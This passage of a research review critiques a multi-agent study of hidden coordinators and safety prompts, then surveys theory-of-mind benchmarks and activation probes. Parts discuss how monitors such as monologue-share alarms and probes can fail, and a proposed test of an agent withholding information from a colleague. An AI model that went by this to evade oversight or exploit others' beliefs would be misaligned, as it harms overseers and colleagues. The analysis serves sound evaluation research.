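Fukui also argues that the task required real analysis, since people without technical training found two of the errors hard in a pretest. But the pretest had only three participants, and Fukui reports that about 10% of them found the SQL injection flaw, which is impossible if each person either found it or did not. Even if the pretest were sound, an error that is hard for non-programmers may be easy for a model trained on large amounts of code.

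### What a perfect score can rule out

Even if the detection rates are correct, a hidden coordinator could have made the teams worse reviewers. A specification with three obvious flaws would not reveal a drop in their chance of catching a subtle flaw from, say, 60% to 40%.

Fukui accepts that the ceiling made the predicted differences "formally untestable", yet calls the lack of variation the study's central finding. The equivalence test, which checked whether detection rates differed by less than 15 percentage points, doesn't resolve this. Fukui notes that the conditions passed because all of them were at the ceiling. Most conditions had only 20 runs with planted errors, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 83% (95% confidence interval). More importantly, the test covered only these three errors, so it doesn't show whether the conditions would differ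 on harder ones.

Fukui also compared the number of keyword hits, which had room to vary. Averages ranged from 41.5 for teams with no leader and no heavy instructions to 48.9 for teams with a hidden coordinator and heavy instructions. The difference between team structures was not significant (p = .069), and its direction was the opposite of what we would expect if hidden coordination damaged the work. However, a longer review can collect more hits without being better.

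Fukui also suggests, based on the perfect scores, that Sonnet's ability may hide "eroded safety margins" that would fail on a slightly harder task. This prediction is testable, but the study has no harder task.

### Why the coordinator wrote more in private

The averages for each role help explain the rise in DI. All of the figures below are for runs with heavy instructions.

| Role | Monologue share | Words of public talk | DD | ORI |
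|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Workers under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 981 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| Workers under a hidden coordinator | 11.2% | 1,143 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Members with no leader | 6.1% | 1,336 | 13.2 | 12.8 |

DI combines monologue share with counts of protective and sexual words. Averaged over all five agents, monologue share was 8.6% in teams with a visible leader and 17.7% in teams with a hidden coordinator. Agents with a hidden coordinator used slightly fewer protective words (28.2 per agent against 30.0), which would reduce DI, and almost the same number of sexual words (7.7 against 7.9). The higher DI therefore comes almost entirely from monologue. About half of the increase in monologue comes from the coordinator and half from the four workers.

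The coordinator may have written more in private simply because its prompt told it that members could not directly see its statements. An agent with no direct audience has little reason to speak publicly, even if it feels no tension between its thoughts and its conduct. The leader's prompt encouraged public statements, since giving instructions and announcing decisions both require them.

The simulation's rules may strengthen this effect. In an earlier series on a similar platform, Fukui made each agent choose between talking, whispering and writing a monologue at every turn. Fukui noted that the share of monologues therefore measures private writing that replaces public speech. Under that rule, an agent that nobody can hear loses almost nothing by writing privately.

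Fukui interprets the coordinator's behaviour using Michel Foucault's account of pastoral power, in which a ruler governs by caring for each subject and knowing that subject's inner state. Fukui argues that a coordinator that must manage the team without being acknowledged withdraws into itself, and illustrates this with a passage in which a coordinator describes being terrified and never mentions coordinating anyone. The passage could equally show that the model was playing the frightened character in the story and had largely ignored its role as coordinator. Coordinators and their workers scored almost the same on DD (11.1 and 11.2), so DD gives no support for a disturbance specific to coordinators.

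The study's largest effect, d = 3.56, compares each coordinator's monologue share with the average for the workers on its own team. This d divides the average gap by how much the gap varied from run to run, which was very little. The more usual formula, which uses the variation between agents, gives a d of 2.73, which is still very large. But visible leaders, like hidden coordinators, had about four times their workers' monologue share, so part of the gap seems to go with being in charge, whether or not the others know it.

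The workers' results are harder to explain away, because workers under a hidden coordinator had the same role prompt as members of leaderless teams but a higher monologue share (d = 0.50). Fukui describes this as contamination by a structure the workers did not know existed. To check that they had not noticed it, Fukui searched 260 worker turns for words such as "puppeteer", "censored" and "hidden". All 16 hits were false positives, 12 about censorship of the Tiananmen protests and four about the invisibility of marginalised groups. This is reasonable evidence that the workers did not openly suspect a coordinator.

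Unlike members of leaderless teams, though, they received policy updates with no visible source, and one of the five agents did not speak to them directly. Either difference could make an agent write more privately. An experiment could separate these causes by sending the same updates to leaderless teams, or by having a computer program issue them without a coordinating agent.

Fukui also found that workers under a hidden coordinator differed more from one another in monologue share (d = 1.93), and interprets this as instability. The standard deviation within a team rose 1.7-fold, from 0.079 to 0.136, while the average share rose 1.8-fold. When most agents write almost no monologue, their shares can't differ much, so a higher average would tend to bring a wider spread.

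### Fukui's checks on the DI result

To check whether the results depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's text is, Fukui ran nine more hidden-coordinator teams with heavy instructions at 0.3 instead of 0.9. The gap between coordinators and workers persisted, although d fell from 3.56 to 1.78. DI was still higher than in the visible-leader teams from the main experiment (g = 0.66), but the confidence interval included zero (−0.28 to 1.89). Fukui calls the results at the two temperatures equivalent because they did not differ significantly, but a comparison with only nine runs at the lower temperature could miss a real difference.

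Obeying the ban on sexual content might raise DI by itself, so Fukui also tested a formula without sexual words. The difference between hidden coordinators and visible leaders grew to g = 1.31. This rules out sexual words as the cause of the difference, but monologue share could still explain it, because the coordinator's prompt may have raised that share directly.

The same problem affects what Fukui calls pathway switching. A second index, the Collective Pathology Index (CPI), adds monologue share to sexual words and subtracts protective ones. Under a hidden coordinator, CPI was 1.94 without heavy instructions and 1.08 with them. Fukui infers that the instructions shifted a disturbance from collective behaviour into individual minds. But CPI and DI always add up to twice the standardised monologue share, as Fukui noted when introducing them. If monologue stays the same and CPI falls, DI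 must rise by the same amount, whatever the agents are doing. DI also did not show the interaction between team structure and instructions that Fukui's explanation would suggest.

### Visibility as protection

From these results and the earlier studies, Fukui concludes that "visibility is the safety mechanism". On this view, agents cope better when they can see where pressure comes from, whether that is a leader or the reasons behind a rule. DI was slightly lower under a visible leader than with no leader, contrary to the registered prediction. Fukui offers this as possible evidence that visibility protects agents, but advises caution because the difference was not significant.

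The earlier studies do not give consistent support either. Fukui cites the finding that ethical rules with reasons produced a lower DI than rules without them, but that result came from Llama in Japanese. For Sonnet 4.5 in English, the model and language of the coordinator study, Fukui found that reasons raised DI (g = 0.56), though not significantly after correction for multiple tests.

Fukui's experiments on censorship also gave mixed results. Hidden censorship of one agent raised CPI more than visible censorship in seven of eight model-language combinations, which fits the principle. But on DI, the index used to compare leaders with hidden coordinators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English scored higher when the censorship was visible (1.41) than when it was hidden (0.74).

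### The effect of heavy instructions

Heavy instructions reduced DD and ORI under all three team structures, and the effects were large. Fukui concludes that the safety prompt suppresses deliberation and concern for others, producing agents that merely comply.

The content of the prompt suggests a less worrying explanation. One of its six principles forbids taking part in exclusion or coercion, and the dilemma is a demand, backed by a threat, to exclude someone. An agent with that rule has less to weigh and may write fewer phrases such as "what if" or "another option". It may also refuse on principle without discussing each colleague by name. Both indices would then fall, although the agent might protect its colleagues just as well. The counts cannot distinguish this from a loss of concern.

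Text length could also matter. The results section describes DD as a raw count, while the appendix describes it as a rate per 1,000 characters. If it is a raw count, a prompt that only made agents write shorter reflections would lower it.

Fukui sorted the agents into types. With heavy instructions, the most common type was "Performative Complier", which combines low DD with low ORI. It made up 54 to 61 of the 125 agents in each of those conditions, compared with 20 or 21 without heavy instructions. This is the same finding in another form, because the types are built from the same counts. The label fits poorly with the four-model study, where every agent had the heavy prompt and Fukui gave Sonnet 4.5 the most favourable of the four profiles. VCAD cannot be used to connect the two sets of types, because it means value consistency across dilemmas in the four-model study and a different measure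 in the coordinator study.

Fukui says the lower DD and ORI replicate a suppression of ethical processing seen in the four-model study. But that study had no lighter condition for comparison, so the coordinator study appears to be the first test of this effect.

Earlier studies, by contrast, had reported effects on DI, which the coordinator study did not replicate. In Fukui's 16-language study, similar instructions raised DI in 15 languages. In another series with Llama, the increase from no safety prompt to the heaviest one ranged from g = 1.20 to g = 4.24. Fukui used that series to argue that groups of language models can serve as a model system for studying how institutions harm people, and named three results that would falsify the argument, including finding no relationship between the complexity of the constraints and DI. The coordinator study found no such relationship with Sonnet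 4.5, though a single null result in one model and one language need not overturn the argument.

### The Llama pilot

Fukui also tried the code review with Llama 3.3 70B in three pilot rounds. Teams found at least one planted error in 8 of 9 runs in the first round, 5 of 8 in the second and 1 of 9 in the third. Fukui describes this as a collapse in Llama's ability to read accurately when working in a team, and warns companies against replacing capable models with cheaper ones in such systems.

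A model does not get tired between separate runs, and the fall from 8 of 9 to 1 of 9 is too large to be a likely accident, so something in the task, the prompts, the scoring or the hosted model probably changed between rounds. Until the cause is known, the decline cannot be attributed to teamwork. The comparison of detection rates also lacks a result for Llama reviewing the same specification alone, which would show how much of the difficulty came from working with others.

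Almost all of Llama's successes were on the ethical problem, the category in which Sonnet had the most hits with clean specifications. According to the text, Llama never found either technical error, but the table gives 11% for SQL injection in the first round, or one run in nine.

Fukui treats Llama as an example of the opposite failure, in which output deteriorates without a change in internal state. The pilot does not establish that Llama's internal state stayed the same, and the earlier series contradicts this, since Llama's DI rose sharply there under heavy instructions. The pilot does show that the specification was poorly suited to comparing conditions, because it was too easy for Sonnet and, by the last round, almost impossible for Llama.

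### A fairer test of the claim

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Fukui's. Telling Sonnet 4.5 to coordinate a team that cannot directly see its statements makes it write much more in private and less in public, and the workers on that team also write somewhat more in private. A long safety prompt reduces the number of words associated with weighing options and naming colleagues. These changes are large and worth explaining, but it is unknown whether they reflect worse reasoning or less concern for others. The study also does not show that a suitable output test would miss the changes.

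Fukui recommends monitoring monologue share in working systems as an early warning. To use it that way, developers would need to know how often a high share precedes a mistake, and the study has no mistakes to analyse. An alarm based on monologue share alone would also go off whenever an agent had been told that others could not hear it.

A better experiment would record private writing and performance in the same runs, on a review that teams sometimes fail. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) includes reviews of this kind. It tested eight leading models on 350 proposed changes to real software and compared their comments with problems that human reviewers had flagged. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of those problems. Newer models may do better, but a hidden coordinator could raise or lower scores in that range.

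Researchers can also decide beforehand what to do if a task is too easy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration form that allows rules such as switching to a reserve set of harder items if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. If Fukui had run a pilot with Sonnet under that rule, Fukui would probably have replaced the specification before the main experiment.

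The form also requires researchers to confirm that data collection has not begun, whereas Fukui's registration was partly retrospective. The timing matters because experiments with agents are easy to rerun. To show how much freedom this gives researchers, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an initial number sways a model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices. Fukui made many such choices in the coordinator study, including adding DD phrases after looking at pilot text from Sonnet.

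Researchers would need to separate the effect of being hidden from the effect of having no audience. In one group of teams, everyone could read the coordinator's messages but believe the coordinator is an ordinary member. In another, the team could know who its leader is but see only summaries of the leader's messages. If monologue share rises only in the second group, the lack of an audience explains the rise. If it rises only in the first, Fukui's account of hidden authority becomes more plausible.

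## Tests of whether models track what others know and want

An agent can mention a colleague many times without working out what the colleague knows. Theory-of-mind tests check more directly whether a model tracks what others know. Test designers decide what each character has seen, so a question about that character's beliefs has a right answer. Most tests score only answers or actions, so they are output benchmarks, but some studies also examine activations.

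### The false-belief task

The standard test is a story in which someone's belief is out of date. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories from a collection called BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The test question is what she believes is in the pitcher.

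A reader has to keep track of both what the pitcher contains and what Noor last saw in it. Someone who follows only the facts will answer "almond milk" whether or not Noor saw the swap, and will be wrong if she missed it. Predicting what Noor will do next is harder because it also depends on what she wants. She wants to serve oat milk, so she will probably use the pitcher if she missed the swap and refill it if she saw it.

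Psychologists introduced this kind of task in 1983 to study when children come to understand other people's beliefs. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski gave models 40 newly written tasks that they could not have memorised, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Some researchers took such results as a sign that theory of mind had emerged in language models. *ToMBench* (2024) describes the rival explanation as a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

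### Passing without tracking beliefs

A model could pass the false-belief version of Noor's story with a simple rule: if the text says someone "does not see" a change, name whatever was there before. Published stories of this type are so similar that a model could learn such a rule without tracking what Noor knows.

Ullman tested for this in 2023 by making small changes to familiar stories. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. Models often failed on changes like this, but *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work that traced many of these errors to mistakes about the physical situation. A model may correctly infer what people believe from what they see, but fail to infer that a transparent bag lets them see the popcorn.

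Paired stories, in which a character sees a change in one version and misses it in the other, give a cleaner check because a model that always answers the same way cannot pass both. Zhu and colleagues report that Mistral-7B was right 95% of the time when the character saw the change and 33% of the time when the character did not. It got both versions right in 31% of scenarios, compared with 97% for GPT-4.

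Questions about chains of beliefs need a similar check. If a test asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks the key is, and Anna is right about what Ben thinks, a model can ignore Anna and still answer correctly. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) calls such questions shortcut-solvable. It separates them from shortcut-resistant questions, where simpler questions, such as where Ben thinks the key is, have different answers from the full question. Only the shortcut-resistant questions show whether a model followed the whole chain.

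Models can also mistake a person's belief for a fact. In an example from *Mechanist* (2026), a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and is then told that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may then answer Los Angeles when asked where the final really is. The study found this kind of error in GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open models.

### Stating a belief and predicting from it

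*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and kept only if three human annotators judged them valid. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

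| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, because it usually answered as if the character knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote about how dangerous the snake was, did not mention that the neighbour could not see inside the toolbox, and gave the same answer.

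Reminding models of their own earlier answers helped much more than general advice to reason. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's answer to it in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. Claude could evidently use the information but often didn't without the reminder. GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgment even with the reminder.

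The design of the test probably exaggerates the gap. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would score well without understanding the stories. The judgment question is also ambiguous. A model that calls it unreasonable to buy mouldy crisps may be judging the purchase by the facts instead of by what Mary knew. Including stories with informed characters, as BigToM's paired versions do, would help with the first problem.

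The size of the gap also depends on how the model is tested. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) scored Llama-3.1-8B on the same stories by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The model scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment, compared with the 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% that Gu and colleagues had reported. The gap between awareness and the average of the other two scores is about 72 percentage points in the newer study and 42 in the older one.

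Saxena and colleagues also tested whether help could close the gap in three open models. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing Llama a related question with its answer, without training, raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score to 14.0%. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap ranged from slightly negative to 8.5 points. The failure to apply a belief therefore depends partly on SimpleToM's questions, and a single average score for "theory of mind" would hide how much this failure varies.

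Longer reasoning does not reliably improve performance either. The two best models in the table above write a chain of thought before answering, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that such models generally did no better than comparable models without one. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one benchmark without the multiple-choice options, which suggests that the answer format caused some of its errors.

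### Acting on a belief

A model that predicts what a character in a story will do is still answering a question about the story. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they never test whether a model adapts its own behaviour to another agent. People who can predict a partner's behaviour usually take it into account when they act, but a language model may not. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to respond well to them "functional" theory of mind.

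Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measure the model's play by its regret, the reward it missed by not playing perfectly:

regret per round = (best possible reward − reward earned) / number of rounds

Both rewards are totals over all the rounds. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, perfect play earns 1 per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of about 1. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to predict the opponent's move, and calculated the regret it would have had if it had acted on its predictions.

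| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted almost every move but played at about chance level. The small DeepSeek model played nearly perfectly, despite predicting poorly. A test of prediction alone would have ranked Llama-2 higher, even though the DeepSeek model was the better player.

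These results are weaker evidence that models track other minds than the terms suggest. The counting program predicts as well as the language models by recording how often each move occurs, so predicting a constant opponent does not require a model of its beliefs. Some of the poor play is also not caused by poor prediction. Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.238 even when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move, nearly three times that of the counting program. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to difficulty reasoning over a long game history.

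In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models on more demanding tasks. Several agents share a simulated house, where each has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which bowl has to move but be unable to reach it, so it has to work out who can and what that agent needs to be told. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so failures probably didn't come from trouble with navigation or handling objects. After each run, they asked the agents what the others knew.

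On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Because this measure of action is stricter than the measure of belief, the averages over single attempts are easier to compare. Four of the models scored as follows.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
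|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, all four models answered belief questions correctly much more often than they completed tasks. This was not true on the standard set, where both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered belief questions correctly. To create the hard set, the researchers had an AI agent write new tasks based on examples. GPT-5.4 and two other current models had failed about 90% of those examples. This method made the tasks harder to complete without necessarily making the belief questions harder, so it probably produced part of the gap between the two scores on the hard set.

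Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of the failures they sampled to breakdowns in coordination, such as withholding information a partner needed, sending a message to the wrong agent or ignoring what a partner could not do. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports that instructing 16 models that process images to reason about others at a particular depth did not reliably change how they acted. Most of the models also failed to give coherent nonverbal signals, and their partners failed to act on the signals they received.

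Making agents write down their beliefs about others does not reliably help them coordinate. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent privately wrote what it expected its teammates to do. In others, it wrote "internal beliefs" about the state of the city, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. Both records are model-written text, not activations. GPT-4o did well with or without the extra text, while weaker models often mispredicted their teammates and coordinated worse as a result. All five models tested are now old. The study scored only the final health of the districts, not the accuracy of the written beliefs, which could pass the contradiction check and still be false.

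### Games that separate depths of reasoning

In many games, a good move does not reveal how far a player thought ahead. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. A level-0 player ignores the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on:

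move at level k = best response to the move at level k − 1

In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70. The best response is 68, which earns 92 in total, and the best response to that is 66. Each further level lowers the request by 2, so a player who asks for 62 has reasoned to level 4. In a simple negotiation over a pool of items, a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves. A level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player, so levels 0 and 2 can't be told apart by their claims alone.

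Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the prompt showed 30 of the opponent's past moves, and the models had to infer how deeply it reasons. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models in each condition, using the least random setting for the second.

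| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Money request (50 to 70) | 49.0% to 91.0% | 80.5% to 90.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41.1% to 86.7% | 55.0% to 65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0% to 92.5% | 10.0% to 18.0% |
| Nash demand game | 49.0% to 88.0% | 0.5% to 2.5% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game when the prompt described the opponent, mostly because it stopped reasoning one level too early. The steps in its chain of thought were generally correct, but there were too few of them.

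Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the chains of thought and recorded what each model expected its opponent to do. When the prompt described the opponent, these stated beliefs almost always matched the model's own moves. This differs from the result in rock, paper, scissors, where older models made predictions in one prompt and moves in another. A newer model that states a belief in its chain of thought just before moving may be more likely to use it. But describing the opponent also makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to work out its opponent's level and only has to repeat a calculation the right number of times.

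The very low scores in the second condition are misleading, because the scoring assumes that the opponent will make the exact move for its level, while the past moves shown to the models vary at random. In the Nash demand game, both players get what they ask for if the total is 20 or less. Otherwise, only the player with the lower request gets anything, and receives 80% of that request. A level-1 opponent should ask for 19, so only 18 is scored as correct. Under the paper's own formula, however, that opponent asks for 19 only about 41% of the time and often asks for less. Against such an opponent, 18 earns about 5.9 on average and 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that studied the past moves carefully would have good reason to give an answer that is scored as wrong.

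The same problem affects what looks like a clear failure to act on a belief. In the money-request game, the models almost always recognised a level-9 opponent, which should ask for 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50. Under the formula, this opponent asks for 52 about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, less than the 70 guaranteed by asking for 70.

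In the second condition, models were right more often when their chain of thought mentioned that the opponent was reasoning about them. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, was right in 21.4% of such trials and 10.4% of the others, across all levels of randomness. Models may write such sentences more often in easier games, so this difference does not show that the mention helped.

### Others' beliefs in activations

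Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B internally represents what a story character believes. They gave the model a story about a character named Noor, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes on its attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was true. Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

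To test whether the model uses this information, they also changed its activations while it answered. They shifted the activations in the direction that the probes linked to false statements that the character believes.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
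| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, altered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random interventions of the same kind had little effect, so the specific direction matters to the answers. In Mistral, the intervention nearly doubled the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly, which suggests that it made the model better at telling them apart. In DeepSeek, that share stayed almost the same. The model gave the outdated belief more often whether or not the character had seen the change, as it would if the intervention had only biased it toward that answer.

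*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps Llama-3-70B takes to answer questions about what characters believe. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The network appears to mark each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and to store the marks for Carla and the cup together with "coffee". When a question asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the network uses those marks to find the second drink and then retrieves the word "coffee". The paper calls this a lookback.

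The main evidence came from patching. While the model processed the question about Carla's cup, whose answer is "coffee", the researchers copied in activations from a run on another story, where the answer was the first drink, "tea". When the activations came from late layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they came from somewhat earlier layers (34 to 52), it answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either question but was the first drink in the original story. The copied activations must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea".

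Another experiment used stories that say whether one character can see the other. If Carla cannot see Bob, the right answer to a question about what she believes is in his bottle is "unknown". Replacing the model's activations for the sentence about visibility with those from a story in which she could see him made the model name the drink instead.

The researchers found similar steps in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. This is good evidence that these models do more than match familiar phrases, at least in short stories that state outright who can see whom. The model had answered all 80 cases correctly, so they do not show what goes wrong when it fails. The lookback also may not be specific to reasoning about minds, because the same steps could track which box belongs on which shelf.

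Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared how language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, handle false beliefs and false photographs. If someone photographs a cat on a chair and the cat then moves to the bed, the photograph no longer matches the world, but no one's belief is involved. One group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The model also relied on this general ability in false-belief stories. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it has additional computations specific to beliefs.

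The *Mechanist* study used activations to correct errors. A small probe detects whether a question is about the facts or about someone's belief, and the software then strengthens the attention head that handles that kind of question. Like the other activation studies, it tested answers to questions rather than agents' actions. An agent could therefore represent a colleague's belief accurately in its activations and still not tell her what she needs to know.

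### Inferring, using and caring about what others know

"Recognising others" can mean inferring what they believe, acting on that inference, or treating them as individuals whose interests count. The tests in this section measure only the first two.

| Study | What it records | Inferring beliefs | Using them | Counting others' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues; Prakash and colleagues | Answers and activations | Yes | Only in predicting a character's actions (Zhu and colleagues) | No |
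| Gu and colleagues | Answers | Yes | Only in predicting or judging a character's actions | No |
| Riemer and colleagues | Predictions and moves | Predicts moves, not beliefs | Yes, to win | No |
| Zhang and Sarkar | Chain of thought and moves | Yes | Yes, for the player's own reward | No |
| Juneja and colleagues | Answers and actions | Yes | Yes, for a set task | No |

An agent can be very good at inferring and using beliefs without caring about the people who hold them. The best rock, paper, scissors player exploits its opponent's habits as fully as possible, and a good swindler needs an accurate idea of what the victim knows. Riemer and colleagues accept that people may not want AI systems to have this ability when their interests conflict.

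No study described here shows an agent that correctly understands others and reaches the correct final result but still disregards their interests. Fukui's ORI was meant to capture recognition of individuals, but it counts names and references to their circumstances. The customer-service audit by Cao and colleagues comes closer because it checked whether successful agents had respected the customer's wishes, but an agent that ignores a wish may have misunderstood it. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from failures in teams of agents, cites work in which capable models coordinated poorly even when helping had no downside for them, and distinguishes this from misjudging what a partner knows. But the group's result also suffers in that case, so an output benchmark could detect the problem.

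An experiment could test for disregard directly with the earlier example of an agent that moves a meeting while one colleague is travelling. In the first version, the agent's score would depend only on the calendar entry, and sending the colleague a message would not lower the score. In the second, the score would depend on the colleague reaching the right room. After each version, the researchers would ask the agent what the colleague knew about the change. If the agent answers both times that she has not seen the update, but warns her only when its score depends on it, neither ignorance nor inability explains its silence in the first version.

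## Reading an agent's beliefs from its activations

When an agent makes a bad move, it may have misunderstood its situation, or it may have understood it and still chosen badly. Researchers can ask the agent what it knows, but the model may compute something for its answer that it did not use for the move. Probes instead read activations recorded at the time of the decision. Two studies from 2026 used probes on an agent moving through a maze, where the researchers know the agent's true position and the best move at every step.

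### How researchers train and test a probe

To train a probe for an agent's position, researchers put the agent in many positions and record its activations at a fixed point in the text, such as the end of the prompt. They label each recording with the true position and train a classifier to predict the label. Given a new recording, the probe returns a probability for each position. Researchers often call these probabilities the agent's beliefs, but an error may come from the probe rather than the agent. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tried to decode whole statements, such as "Greg is a nurse", to help evaluators notice when a model's response does not match what it has read.

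An agent in a small maze visits the same cells many times. If a cell appears in both the training and the test data, a probe can succeed by memorising that cell's activations. Researchers therefore keep some states out of training and test the probe on those.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested whether activations could predict if a model would give in when a user disputed its answer. The study measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In one model, the probe scored 0.79 on the 52 conversations used to build it. With 355 conversations the score fell to 0.62, and on questions the probe had not seen it was 0.53. The same method scored 1.0 on a difference known to be present, so it could detect a strong signal.

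Another check is a control task that a probe could solve without detecting the property of interest, such as predicting randomly assigned labels. Mechanistic Validity's *Representational Mode* gives an example in which a probe identifies singular and plural nouns with 94% accuracy and random labels with 51%. If it had scored 90% on the random labels, memorising could have explained most of its success on the nouns.

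A probe should also predict better than a classifier that uses only the visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that counted words. Language models trained to predict correctness from the same text did better than the word-counting classifier, and the probe did not outperform all of them.

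Even a probe that passes these tests may have learned something that only correlates with the property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed after simple changes to the statements, such as negation.

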